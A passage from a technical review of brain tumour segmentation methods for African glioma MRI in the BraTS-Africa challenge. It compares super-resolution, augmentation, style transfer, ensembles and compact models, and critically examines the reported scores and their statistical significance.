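Processing cannot make a scan more informative about the patient's tumour. Super-resolution can still help by adding general knowledge from other patients' scans, such as how sharp an enhancing rim usually is, but a segmentation network pre-trained on 1,251 source cases can learn much of that directly.

Zhao and colleagues caution that their result does not prove super-resolution useless. They had no time to try other super-resolution models. They were also unsure whether the usual preprocessing and the same length of training were adequate for enlarged scans.

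Their second concern is serious. Doubling the resolution in every direction gives eight times as many voxels. Their segmentation model worked on blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, which span 128 mm on the original grid but only 64 mm on the doubled one. A spherical tumour of 163 mL is 68 mm across, so the typical African tumour would no longer fit in a block. This loss of context may have cancelled a small benefit from the higher resolution. The experiment also started from scans that BraTS had already interpolated to 1 mm, so the super-resolution network had to sharpen slices that were mostly averages of their neighbours, a kind of blur it may never have trained on.

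An invented detail is more dangerous than a missing one. A network trained to minimise squared error returns roughly the average of all the high-resolution images that could explain a low-resolution one, so it tends to blur away small lesions. An adversarial network, which trains against a second network that tries to spot fakes, produces a single sharp, plausible image that may be wrong. *Pretext Task Adversarial Learning for Unpaired Low-field to Ultra High-field MRI Synthesis* (2025) warns that misrepresenting structures such as brain lesions poses risks in diagnosis, especially when the low-field input is noisy.

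Sharpened images are safer when they are not used to identify the tumour. *SynthSR* describes using the tool of that name on the 1,251 labelled BraTS gliomas. The team used synthetic T1 images to align the patients, then mapped where gliomas tend to occur from the existing manual outlines. For alignment, the synthetic image only has to be accurate enough to position the brain correctly. Even that may be difficult with African scans, since SynthSR failed on the Nigerian scans collected by Wogu and colleagues.

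### Offline augmentation on 60 cases

Augmentation creates new training cases by altering existing ones. Online augmentation alters images at random during training, so the network almost never processes exactly the same image twice. nnU-Net does this by default, with rotations, scaling, flips, elastic deformation, noise, changes of brightness and contrast, and simulated low resolution. Offline augmentation creates and stores a fixed set of altered copies before training.

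Kalu and Emegoakor compared offline and online augmentation. They made five copies of each of the 60 African cases, using random shifts and rotations, elastic deformation and added noise, giving 360 cases in total. They trained one nnU-Net on these and another on the 60 originals with nnU-Net's online augmentation. The challenge server scored both on the 35 validation cases.

| Measure | 60 original cases | 360 cases with offline copies |
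|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour Dice | 0.925 | 0.916 |
| Tumour core Dice | 0.894 | 0.857 |
| Enhancing tumour Dice | 0.894 | 0.842 |
| Mean lesion-wise Dice | 0.848 | 0.808 |
| Mean NSD at 1 mm | 0.844 | 0.753 |
| Mean NSD at 0.5 mm | 0.555 | 0.380 |

The whole-tumour Dice of 0.84 and core Dice of 0.82 in the abstract do not match these results. They correspond instead to the lesion-wise scores for enhancing tumour (0.836) and core (0.822), so the 0.84 is probably mislabelled. This nnU-Net scored 0.925 on the whole tumour and did as well there as the one in *Training Beyond Convergence*.

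Kalu and Emegoakor suggest that the copies contained unrealistic anatomy or brightness. The boundary scores point to resampling, a more mundane cause. On a 1 mm grid, a tolerance of 0.5 mm accepts little except an exact match. The share of exactly matching surface fell from 55% to 38% while the whole-tumour Dice hardly changed, so many boundaries must have been off by about one voxel. Rotating or deforming a scan means resampling it, which blurs the image slightly and moves the edges of the labels by up to half a voxel. Five in six training cases had probably been resampled this way. nnU-Net's online augmentation also resamples, but it leaves most training blocks unrotated and unscaled.

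Three other differences between the runs make the comparison hard to interpret. The augmented run lasted 100 epochs and the original run 85. The original run used five-fold cross-validation, so its predictions may have come from five networks, compared with one for the augmented run. Kalu and Emegoakor list online augmentation only for the original run. If they switched it off for the augmented run, the experiment compared five fixed copies per patient with new copies generated throughout training. An nnU-Net epoch has a fixed number of steps regardless of dataset size, so the augmented run, with 360 cases, also processed each real scan only about a fifth as often.

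Offline copies can also make the internal score overstate how well the network will do on new patients, because software that splits the 360 cases at random can put copies of one patient in both the training and validation sets. This problem does not affect the score on the challenge server's 35 patients.

### The system that won in 2025

Ankomah and colleagues won the 2025 BraTS-Africa task with offline augmentation, the approach that had done worse in Kalu and Emegoakor's experiment. They enlarged the African training set with what they call segmentation-aware augmentation, in which the procedure uses the tumour outline as well as the image. They then trained three kinds of network on the enlarged set:

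- MedNeXt, a convolutional network with a design borrowed from transformers.
- SegMamba, which processes the scan as a long sequence so that distant parts can influence each other.
- Residual-Encoder U-Net, a version of nnU-Net with shortcut connections in its contracting arm, which make a deeper network easier to train.

The best single network was a MedNeXt trained for 1,000 epochs, with a lesion-wise Dice of 0.86 and a lesion-wise NSD of 0.81. A combination of all three networks, each trained for 500 epochs, gave the most balanced results across the tumour regions.

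Both teams stored altered copies of the scans, so offline augmentation cannot be harmful in itself. Ankomah and colleagues trained five to ten times as long as Kalu and Emegoakor, which gives a network time to learn from a larger set. They also combined stronger networks and used the outline to guide their augmentation. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome.

It is unclear how much the augmentation contributed, because Ankomah and colleagues mainly compared networks, training lengths and model combinations. The closest control is the MedNeXt that Musah and colleagues trained on African cases without offline augmented copies. It scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower than the winners' MedNeXt, but training length also differed. In *Training Beyond Convergence*, an nnU-Net with only its default augmentation reached 0.860 after 3,500 epochs. *EMedNeXt*, another 2025 entry, scored 0.897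 on validation, higher than the winners' best of 0.867. Its team credits a larger region of interest, an improved network and model combination, not augmentation.

### Augmentation that changes only the tumour

A cleaner test comes from BraTS-GoAT 2026, whose validation set mixes African gliomas with other brain tumours. Grande, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Brain Tumor Segmentation with Self-Training and Tumor-Aware Deformations*, describe an online method that deforms the tumour and leaves the rest of the brain alone. In simplified form, it computes

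I′(p) = I(p + w(p) × u(p))

where I is the image, p a position, u a random displacement and w a weight that is 1 in the tumour and fades smoothly to 0 just outside it. The displacement is either a smooth random warp of up to 9 voxels or a change of size by a factor of 0.65 to 1.45. The software moves the labels by the same displacement as the image. It alters half of the eligible training blocks and skips tumours under 50 voxels, where interpolation would do too much damage.

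Enlarging a tumour's diameter by a factor of 1.45 triples its volume, so a 100 mL tumour can grow to about 300 mL. That covers the median African tumour and the largest measured in Ibadan. The method is therefore one of the few that address late presentation as well as image quality. But it leaves the surrounding brain unchanged, which is unrealistic because a real 300 mL tumour would push the midline across. It also enlarges the rim and the dead core by the same factor, whereas a tumour that has grown for months may have proportionally more dead tissue.

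Grande and colleagues trained an nnU-Net on 1,351 labelled cases with and without this step and scored both versions on 451 validation patients. With the step, mean Dice rose from 0.812 to 0.819 and mean HD95 fell from 30.6 to 25.3 mm. Because a completely missed or invented region is assigned an HD95 of 373 mm, the drop is equivalent to about 19 fewer such failures among 1,353 region scores. On 68 cases held out from the training data, Dice did not improve (0.813 without the step and 0.809 with it). The benefit may be limited to unfamiliar tumours, although a gain of 0.007 could easily go undetected in so few cases. The organisers do not score the African cases separately, so it is unknown whether their segmentations improved.

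*On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) describes the system that won the adult glioma task of BraTS 2025. A pre-trained generative network inserts artificial tumours into scans during training, which avoids storing thousands of altered 3D scans. The winning entry combined three nnU-Net models, one of them trained without artificial tumours, so the win is again only indirect evidence for the augmentation. The task also covered tumours after treatment and had far more training data than BraTS-Africa.

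### Style transfer

Neural style transfer takes two images and produces a third with the layout of one and the texture of the other. Chepchirchir and colleagues took an African scan as the content and a randomly chosen BraTS-GLI scan as the style. They passed both through VGG19, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. Let F_i(p) be the response of filter i at position p. The style of an image is the set of products

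G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) × F_j(p)

Adding up over all positions discards where a texture occurs and keeps only which textures occur together. The algorithm then adjusts a new image x to minimise

L(x) = α × Σ (F(x) − F(content))² + β × Σ (G(x) − G(style))²

The first term preserves the African patient's anatomy, and the second makes the texture more like that of the BraTS-GLI scan. The new image keeps the African patient's outline as its label. VGG19 works on two-dimensional images, so neighbouring slices can have slightly different textures.

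Before trying this, Chepchirchir and colleagues ran their domain-shift test on a baseline U-Net. Adding the African cases to BraTS-GLI changed its cross-validated Dice after 30 epochs from 0.89 to 0.88, which was not significant (p = 0.17). Leaving out four poor-quality African scans made no difference either. As with their nnU-Net, the African cases were too small a share of the data for even a severe domain shift to show up in the average.

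For the style transfer, the team fine-tuned a 2D nnU-Net on the African scans and their restyled copies. They show one validation patient in whom the network outlined a tumour only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the original scans alone might have achieved the same, but they did not test this. They also give no average score for the fine-tuned network on African patients, so their claim of a significant improvement rests on that one patient.

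The design could make segmentation worse in two ways. The network will be used on African scans, but the copies resemble BraTS-GLI scans, so they make the training data less representative. Style transfer also filled in missing parts of some scans. Chepchirchir and colleagues count this as a benefit, but the added tissue is invented and the tumour outline does not extend into it. If the original scan cut off part of a tumour, the network would learn to treat the invented continuation as healthy.

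### Simulating African image quality on source scans

The reverse direction looks more promising, because it would make the scans of 1,251 labelled source patients look like African scans. No published study seems to have degraded BraTS-GLI scans to African quality, trained on them and reported the result on African patients. Standard nnU-Net training on BraTS-GLI comes closest, because its augmentation simulates low resolution. But this simulation coarsens the image by at most a factor of two, while the African slices are 3 to 5 mm thick on a 1 mm grid.

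The computation would be simple. For a slice thickness of n millimetres, average each group of n neighbouring 1 mm slices,

J_k = (1/n) × (I_(k−1)n+1 + … + I_kn)

and interpolate the result back to 1 mm, as the BraTS pipeline does. Many BraTS-GLI scans began as thick slices themselves, so the simulation would add little to those.

Related work simulates weaker magnets for other purposes. *Deep learning of personalized priors from past MRI scans* (2025) tested faster image reconstruction on follow-up scans of 12 glioblastoma patients, with the resolution reduced to 1.5 mm and noise added. *Subject-Specific Low-Field MRI Synthesis via a Neural Operator* (2026) trained a network to convert high-field T1 and T2 scans into low-field ones. It used scans of healthy people only, and the team notes that lesions may alter the conversion. Neither method would help much on BraTS-Africa, whose scans come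 from 1.5 T machines, but a model for Nigeria's many scanners below 0.3 T would need something similar.

Imitating one scanner exactly may also be the wrong aim. *SynthSeg* (2021) trained a network to label brain anatomy on artificial scans with random contrast and resolution. Versions trained on scans that imitated the target scans' resolution scored 1.4 Dice points lower on average, and versions trained on scans that imitated both contrast and resolution scored 2.6 lower. *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (2025) used the same kind of randomisation for segmenting scans from very weak magnets. The network handled very low tissue contrast well but remained vulnerable to artefacts not simulated in training.

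The choice of artefacts to simulate in augmentation matters, and ghosting is an obvious candidate because nnU-Net's default augmentation does not include it. When Mielcarz and colleagues added ghosting to African scans, the overlap between a model's labels for the original and altered scans was 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the strongest, averaged over 17 healthy tissues and the tumour.

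A degraded BraTS-GLI scan would also keep the outline drawn on the sharper original, so the network would learn to recover the true edge from a blurred image. The African reference outlines come from thick slices, which make tumours look larger, so such a network could get a lower Dice score on BraTS-Africa because its outlines were more accurate. A fair test would need some patients scanned with both thin and thick slices.

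## Ensembles, compact models and the results of the BraTS-Africa challenges

The BraTS-Africa challenge tests competing methods on the same hidden set of patients. Adewole and colleagues described its first two editions in *Neuro-Oncology Advances* in 2026. The organisers ranked nine teams with members from 12 countries in 2023 and six teams from seven countries in 2024. The top six methods of 2024 had a Dice score 9.4% higher and an HD95 57.21% lower than in 2023.

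BraTS publishes the leading places for each year. The table names each team by its first author.

| Year | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Myronenko | Amod | Huang |
| 2024 | Parida | Zhao | Hashmi |
| 2025 | Ankomah | Boonzaier and Barakat (tied) | Jaheen |

Barakat's team wrote *Training Beyond Convergence*, and Jaheen's team wrote *EMedNeXt*. In June 2026 the list still ended with 2025. The 2026 BraTS-GoAT task includes African gliomas, but the organisers do not score them separately from the other tumours.

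### What the 2024 improvement can show

The task format did not change between 2023 and 2024. *BraTS orchestrator* (Kofler, Rosier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software that runs the winning algorithms, lists the same four sequences, alignment steps and tumour labels for both years. Amod's team in 2023 and Parida's in 2024 both had 60 African training cases, but the validation set grew from 15 patients to 35.

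It is unclear whether the hidden African test set contained the same patients in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 BraTS design document does not list the African task as new, and the 2025 document describes test data that mix reused and new cases across all tasks. The 2023 and 2024 test sets may therefore overlap only partly.

The scoring probably changed, since BraTS became more lenient towards small false positives in 2024. If the organisers did not rescore the 2023 entries under the new rule, some of the improvement in both measures comes from the rule change.

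In a test set of 20 patients, completely missing a region in one patient would add almost 19 mm to the mean HD95 for that region. One fewer miss could therefore produce nearly all of a fall from 35 mm to 15 mm, which would be a 57% improvement. The 9.4% figure is also ambiguous, because it could be relative or in percentage points, and the 2023 baseline could be all nine teams or only the best six.

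Better methods probably explain part of the improvement. Kofler and colleagues' summary shows that all three leading teams in 2024 pre-trained their networks, whereas in 2023 Amod's team did and Huang's did not. In the winning team's experiment, pre-training raised Dice by 6% in relative terms and lowered HD95 by 38%. If few teams pre-trained in 2023, wider use of the technique could account for more than half of the reported gains.

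### How the 2024 winner worked

Parida, Capellán-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Glioma Segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa using Transfer Learning*, first computed 107 radiomic features, which are numbers describing shape and brightness, for each training patient's whole tumour on every MRI sequence. They used principal component analysis to reduce these to nine values that kept 99% of the variation, and a clustering algorithm to group similar tumours. They then drew equally from each group to build five folds, so that every network would train on a similar mix of tumours.

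They trained an nnU-Net and a MedNeXt on each fold of the 1,251 BraTS-GLI cases for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned them on the African folds. To combine the two types of network, they averaged the outputs with weights based on cross-validation:

X = 0.4722 × nnU-Net + 0.5278 × MedNeXt

In post-processing, the last step, the software assigned each predicted tumour to a cluster and deleted isolated regions smaller than that cluster's threshold. If enhancing tumour made up too small a share of the whole tumour, the software relabelled it as necrotic core. Relabelling avoids the BraTS penalty for marking enhancement where the reference has none, and leaves the tumour core unchanged.

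The challenge server scored each version on the 35 validation patients.

| Version | Lesion-wise Dice, ET | TC | WT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, African data only | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.886 | 0.836 |
| MedNeXt, pre-trained | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| nnU-Net, pre-trained | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.925 | 0.886 |
| Both combined | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.927 | 0.887 |
| Both combined, with post-processing | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.887 |

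Nearly all of the gain came from pre-training. Cross-validation had given MedNeXt the larger weight, but nnU-Net did better on the validation patients, and adding MedNeXt to it raised the mean by only 0.002. Post-processing did not change the mean, which is unsurprising because the team's search set 22 of the 27 size thresholds to zero, along with eight of the nine thresholds for relabelling enhancing tumour, and so left most tumours almost unchanged.

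The paper reports that post-processing cut the whole-tumour HD95 from 14.003 to 4.003 mm. The second figure is almost certainly a misprint for 14.003. The two differ by exactly 10 mm, and removing enough false lesions to lower HD95 that much would have raised the Dice score, which fell slightly instead.

No test compares the sorted folds with random ones, so their contribution is unknown. In the ablation of SegFormer3D+, a similar sorting step added about 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

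All of these are validation scores, although the abstract reports them in the same sentence as the first place. The organisers ranked the teams on hidden test patients, and Parida and colleagues do not give their test scores. Zhao's team, which came second, averaged 0.883 on the validation set. If that score is also lesion-wise, the top two teams' validation scores differed by 0.004.

### Why combining networks helps only a little

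Averaging several networks, known as ensembling, cancels errors that the networks do not share. Suppose each of M networks has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

Averaging ten networks whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 45%, but at a correlation of 0.9 the reduction is only 9%. The errors of networks fine-tuned on BraTS-Africa are likely to be highly correlated, since with five folds any two networks share 36 of the 48 African patients in each training set. Averaging also cannot correct an error shared by every network, such as missing oedema that is faint on FLAIR.

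In *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods*, Musah's team used the STAPLE algorithm to combine three sets of outlines, two from nnU-Net and one from MedNeXt. The result had a lesion-wise mean of 0.830, compared with 0.824 for the best of its three components and 0.841 for a fine-tuned MedNeXt that the team left out of the combination. The team nevertheless concludes that the combination beat every individual model.

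*EMedNeXt* shows a larger benefit. Its team pre-trained MedNeXt networks for 150 epochs on 1,255 cases, which already included the African ones, then fine-tuned them for 50 epochs with most of the weights frozen. The best single network had a lesion-wise mean of 0.884 on the validation set, and averaging several fine-tuned networks raised it to 0.896. Adjusting the post-processing thresholds afterwards left Dice unchanged and raised NSD at 0.5 mm by 0.002.

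The team credits a second network variant with "a boost in performance", but after fine-tuning it scored 0.878, below the first variant's 0.884. Fine-tuning raised the first variant's NSD at 0.5 mm from 0.47 to 0.53 but left the second variant's at 0.51. The slices are 3 to 5 mm thick, so the scans are too coarse vertically to show the true border to within 0.5 mm. A gain at that tolerance may come partly from the network learning the annotators' habits.

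Ensembles remain standard in the challenge despite these small gains. *GLIMS-MedNeXt* (2026), from the proceedings of the 2025 challenge, describes another ensemble built for African scans.

### Long training and the 2025 test scores

In *Training Beyond Convergence*, training an nnU-Net for 3,500 epochs instead of 200 raised its lesion-wise Dice on the validation patients by 0.039 for enhancing tumour and 0.030 for the tumour core, but lowered it by 0.006 for the whole tumour. The standard deviation for enhancing tumour fell from 0.257 to 0.201, so the extra training probably improved a few poor segmentations.

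For its final entry, the team planned to use the 3,500-epoch network for enhancing tumour and core and the 200-epoch network for the whole tumour. This hybrid averaged 0.851, below the 0.860 of the 3,500-epoch network alone. Its whole-tumour NSD at 0.5 mm was 0.541, the same as the 3,500-epoch network's, while the 200-epoch network scored 0.552, so the team may not have combined the two as intended.

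Two of the 2025 teams published their scores on the hidden test set.

| Entry | Place | Test Dice, ET | TC | WT | Mean | Mean NSD at 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EMedNeXt* | third | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 0.891 | 0.842 |
| *Training Beyond Convergence*, hybrid | joint second | 0.854 | 0.858 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.841 |

The third-placed team had the higher Dice score and an equal NSD, so the organisers evidently do not rank by a simple average of these scores. Small differences in how they combine the measures could reorder the leading teams. The final places are therefore a poor guide for a hospital choosing a method.

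Repeated tuning on the validation set did not visibly inflate either result. *EMedNeXt* scored 0.896 on the validation patients and 0.891 on the test patients, while the hybrid rose from 0.851 to 0.875. Since one score fell and the other rose, the results suggest that the test patients were not easier or harder for all models.

### Which gains are larger than the noise

All of the changes below come from the same 35 validation patients, and the scores are mean lesion-wise Dice.

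| Change | Team | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training nnU-Net on BraTS-GLI | Parida | 0.836 | 0.886 | 0.050 |
| Replacing the older MedNeXt design | Jaheen | 0.839 | 0.873 | 0.034 |
| Training for 3,500 epochs instead of 200 | Barakat | 0.839 | 0.860 | 0.021 |
| Combining fine-tuned MedNeXts | Jaheen | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.012 |
| Fine-tuning after merged pre-training | Jaheen | 0.873 | 0.884 | 0.011 |
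| Combining outlines with STAPLE | Musah | 0.824 | 0.830 | 0.006 |
| Adding MedNeXt to nnU-Net | Parida | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.002 |
| Post-processing | Parida, Jaheen | no change | no change | 0.000 |

Whether a gain is statistically significant depends on how much it varies between patients. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.1 across patients, the 95% interval for the mean gain is about ±0.034, so the pre-training gain would be significant and the gain from the new MedNeXt design borderline. The smaller gains would be significant only if the two versions performed almost identically on every patient.

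The assumption of 0.1 may be too low for lesion-wise Dice, where removing one false lesion can double a patient's score. Suppose pre-training removed one false lesion in each of four patients, raising each score by 0.45, and changed nothing for the other 31. The mean gain would be 0.051 with an interval of ±0.050, so even the largest gain in the table would barely exceed the margin of error.

Amod's, Adhikari's and Zhao's teams also found that pre-training improved on training with African cases alone, so it has more support than this single result. No independent team has repeated any of the other gains with the same method. Long training is the most promising of these because it also improved whole-scan Dice, but it was run only once, so the effect of a different random starting point is unknown.

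### A compact model and what it gives up

*Resource-Efficient Glioma Segmentation on Sub-Saharan MRI* (Sidume, Soula and colleagues, 2025) describes BrainUNet, a 3D U-Net with attention gates built for hospitals with little computing power. It has about 22 million parameters and takes up 91.4 MB. The team pre-trained it on BraTS 2021 for 30 epochs and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on 50 African cases, keeping ten back for validation.

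BrainUNet's Dice scores were 0.76 for enhancing tumour, 0.80 for the non-enhancing core and 0.85 for the surrounding FLAIR signal, compared with 0.52, 0.47 and 0.62 without pre-training. The non-enhancing core and FLAIR labels may be wrong, because elsewhere the paper gives similar scores of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.87 for enhancing tumour, tumour core and whole tumour, the regions that the challenge normally scores.

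The compact model's lesion-wise mean was 0.743. On the same 35 patients, Parida's ensemble scored 0.887 and Jaheen's 0.896, both about 0.15 higher. This gap is much larger than any gain in the table above and is unlikely to be due to chance.

File size is not a good explanation either. Sidume and colleagues compare their network with a "MedNeXt Ens." of more than 50 million parameters, but every score listed for it matches the single MedNeXt from Musah's team. Musah's team used the medium version with the smallest filters, which has 17.6 million parameters according to Parida and colleagues. It is smaller than BrainUNet and scored 0.08 higher. At the usual four bytes per parameter, it would take up about 70 MB.

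Training and input probably matter more. BrainUNet was trained briefly, on scans cropped to 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, which is too small to contain a whole adult brain. It also does not use the plain T1 scan. This would help a clinic that lacks the sequence, but radiologists need plain T1 to distinguish blood from true enhancement, and BrainUNet scored lowest on enhancing tumour.

On five validation cases, BrainUNet took an average of 56 seconds per scan on an Intel Xeon processor and 31 seconds on a Tesla P100 graphics card. A graphics card normally speeds up a 3D network by much more than 1.8 times, so loading and preparing the data may account for much of both times. These times exclude aligning, resampling and skull-stripping the scans, which BraTS had already done but a hospital would have to do first. The Xeon is a server processor, and Sidume and colleagues acknowledge that they still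 need to test weaker machines.

### Computing limits

A large ensemble is slow to run but does not need much memory. The *EMedNeXt* software runs its networks one after another and adds up the outputs, so it holds only one network in memory at a time. Running time grows with the number of networks and mirrored copies of the scan. Two types of network with five folds each, run on eight mirrored versions, need 80 passes. If one pass took a minute on an ordinary processor, the ensemble would take 80 minutes.

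Most of that work adds very little accuracy. Dropping MedNeXt from Parida's system would halve the number of networks and lower the mean validation Dice by 0.002. Using one fold instead of five would save more work, though Parida and colleagues do not report how much this would lower accuracy.

Training is harder to do locally. Parida's team used a graphics card with 40 GB of memory. If fine-tuning lasted 200 epochs like pre-training, their ten networks needed 4,000 epochs, slightly more than the number in the five-day run in *Training Beyond Convergence*. Jaheen's team had four professional graphics cards. Musah's, Sidume's and Barakat's teams all came through a summer school for African medical imaging and relied on computing time from Canada's Digital Research Alliance. DQBM also describes unequal computing resources and participation as a continuing problem in the challenge.

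Hospitals may not need to train models locally, however. The Children's National Hospital team in Washington, which won in 2024, shares its algorithm online, according to Children's National's *AI for good*. Running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one.

### Use by clinicians

African clinicians do not appear to have used or rated these models' outputs in any test. The papers on Parida's system, *EMedNeXt*, the long-trained nnU-Net and BrainUNet evaluate the models only by scores against reference outlines. African clinicians have contributed in other ways. One of BrainUNet's developers works in the radiology department of Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital in Nigeria, and Nigerian volunteers corrected software-drawn outlines to make the dataset. That correction work is the closest to clinical use, but the organisers have not published how long it took or how much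 the volunteers changed.

Kofler and colleagues write that BraTS algorithms have seen little clinical adoption, and attribute much of this to technical obstacles. Their package lets a user run winning algorithms, including those from BraTS-Africa, with a few lines of Python. But it reads and writes NIfTI files, whereas hospital image archives use DICOM. The tumour outlines it produces also match the scan after alignment to a brain template, so someone has to transform them back to the original scan before planning radiotherapy. Kofler and colleagues plan to add DICOM support and this transformation.

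Installing the package originally required Docker, which needs administrator rights that a hospital may not grant, but it now also works with an alternative, Singularity. Many of the algorithms still need a graphics card, and the BraTS-Africa ones need all four sequences, including the contrast-enhanced scan that some patients cannot afford.

Kofler and colleagues also write that the winning models can match expert neuroradiologists, but caution that reference outlines based on software may exaggerate the agreement. A high average can also hide serious errors. On the 2025 test set, *EMedNeXt* had a mean Dice of 0.882 for the tumour core, with a standard deviation of 0.175. A group of 20 patients would give almost exactly those figures if 18 scored 0.94 and two scored 0.36. A doctor would have to check all 20 outlines to find the two bad ones.
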